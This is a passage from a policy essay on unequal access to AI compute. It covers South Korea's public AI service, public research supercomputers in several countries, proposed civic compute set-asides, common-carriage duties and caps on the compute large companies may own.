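Lee also proposed a "data dividend", which CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* describes as economic benefits for people who share records of how they use AI. That would give poorer people a stronger reason to give up their privacy. For example, a tenant could earn a few points by sharing the conversation in which she told her agent the most rent she would pay.

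The state has promised to fund free use only until 2028. Bae wants the companies to keep the service free after that, but they will need to find the money. A legal entitlement would be harder to withdraw.

Even a permanent service would leave open whether the agent is loyal to its user or to the government. A Korean who disagrees with her tax bill might ask for help from an agent that the government pays for and connects to the tax office. Public defenders show that the state can pay someone to argue against it, but their professional duties to their clients took a long time to develop. In TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, asks whether the government, the company behind a public agent or both would be responsible when the agent causes harm.

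AI for All should raise the minimum level of access to AI in South Korea, particularly for the third of the population that hasn't used it. It won't narrow the compute gap much, since a large company can still buy as many agents as it likes. The program's connections to government may help people more than its chips do. The government plans to introduce 31 AI-based public services this year and 15 next year, and to add them to AI for All over time.

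At the same December meeting, Lee asked officials to look into opening the property register so that AI could easily compile property statistics. A similar step in England, with a public record of signed rents, would need almost no compute and would remove the landlord's biggest advantage over the tenant.

### Public computers for research

Most public compute elsewhere is for researchers. Goodman mentions Empire AI in New York and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US federal effort to combine government and commercial compute, but neither offers a tenant an AI agent.

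| Place | Scheme | Size | Main users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | NAIRR pilot | A mixture of federal and donated resources | Researchers and teachers |
| California | CalCompute | A 2025 law asked for a plan by January 2027 | The plan has to settle this |
| European Union | JUPITER, in Germany | About 24,000 chips | Researchers and some companies |
| Britain | Isambard-AI, in Bristol | 5,448 chips | Researchers and some companies |
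| India | IndiaAI | More than 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |

The chips in JUPITER and Isambard-AI are each roughly equivalent to an H100. India's chips are a mixture of types, and private companies own many of them. The Indian government subsidises the hourly price of using them, bringing it down to about 65 rupees, or less than a dollar. Even if all 38,000 of India's chips matched an H100, they would amount to less than 1% of the compute Google owns.

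Ordinary people can still benefit indirectly. A university law clinic could use a public computer to train a model on tribunal decisions, then let any tenant use the model. But a clinic would have to apply for computing time, and it would compete with climate scientists and drug researchers.

### Duties on the companies that own compute

Goodman proposes requiring companies that build data centres to set aside some "civic compute credits" for non-profit groups, local governments and schools, which would expand public compute without governments having to build it all. She compares this to the channels that American cable companies had to reserve for public use. If a data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents set aside 1%, those 3,000 H100-equivalents would be more than half the size of Isambard-AI and could run about 63,000 agents at once on medium-length requests.

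She also wants some combination of three older types of rule for companies that control access to compute:

- **Common carriage** would require a provider to serve anyone who asked on reasonable terms, as telephone companies traditionally had to.
- **Non-discrimination** would stop it from giving its own products or favoured customers better terms.
- **Interconnection** would require different companies' systems to work together, which could make it easier to move an agent from one provider to another.

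These rules would help most when a provider has a reason to exclude someone. For example, a cloud company that sells its own shopping agent couldn't refuse to rent chips to a competing agent that finds customers better prices. A tenants' association could insist on the same bulk terms as a landlord.

But a landlord that pays the same price per token as its tenants can still afford a thousand times as many tokens. And even a provider with a duty to serve everyone has to ration compute when demand exceeds supply, whether by price, by queue or by some rule about who needs it most.

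Some legal scholars doubt that common carriage is a good model for the internet. *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024) questions whether common carriage is a coherent field of law and whether it helps in judging internet regulation. The paper is mainly about laws on what social media companies must carry, so its criticism applies less directly to a company that rents out chips.

Set-asides could also discourage investment. Suppose companies planned to build 100 units of compute, but a 10% set-aside made some projects unprofitable, so they built only 95. The public would get 9.5 units and everyone else would have 85.5. If they built only 50, the public would get 5, and higher prices might hurt people who bought compute beyond their allowance. The actual effect would depend on how profitable the data centres were. A government could avoid most of this problem by paying for the public share, but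 taxpayers would bear the cost.

The other danger is that a government allocating compute could refuse it to its critics or monitor how they used it. Private ownership doesn't fully protect against this, though, as the US government's order to Anthropic showed. Spreading public compute among universities, councils and charities, as Goodman's credits would, seems safer than putting one ministry in charge.

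### Limits on the largest users

A government could instead limit how much compute any one company may own. Under a cap of 10% of the world's total, Google would have had to sell about 3 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Other large companies would probably have bought them, because few individuals could have.

Google would then have 40% of its previous compute. This might help its competitors, but it would make little difference to a person with billions of times less compute. If the limit applied in only one country, companies could build elsewhere and foreign competitors could keep growing.

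Limiting how much compute a company owns would work poorly, because about half of Google's compute serves its cloud business. A limit on use would have to separate the compute Google uses itself from what it rents out. Goodman proposes making companies disclose how much capacity they control, who gets it and on what terms, which would provide some of the necessary figures. Regulators would also have to stop companies from evading the limit by dividing their compute among subsidiaries. Page limits at a tribunal avoid these problems because they don't depend on how much compute anyone has.
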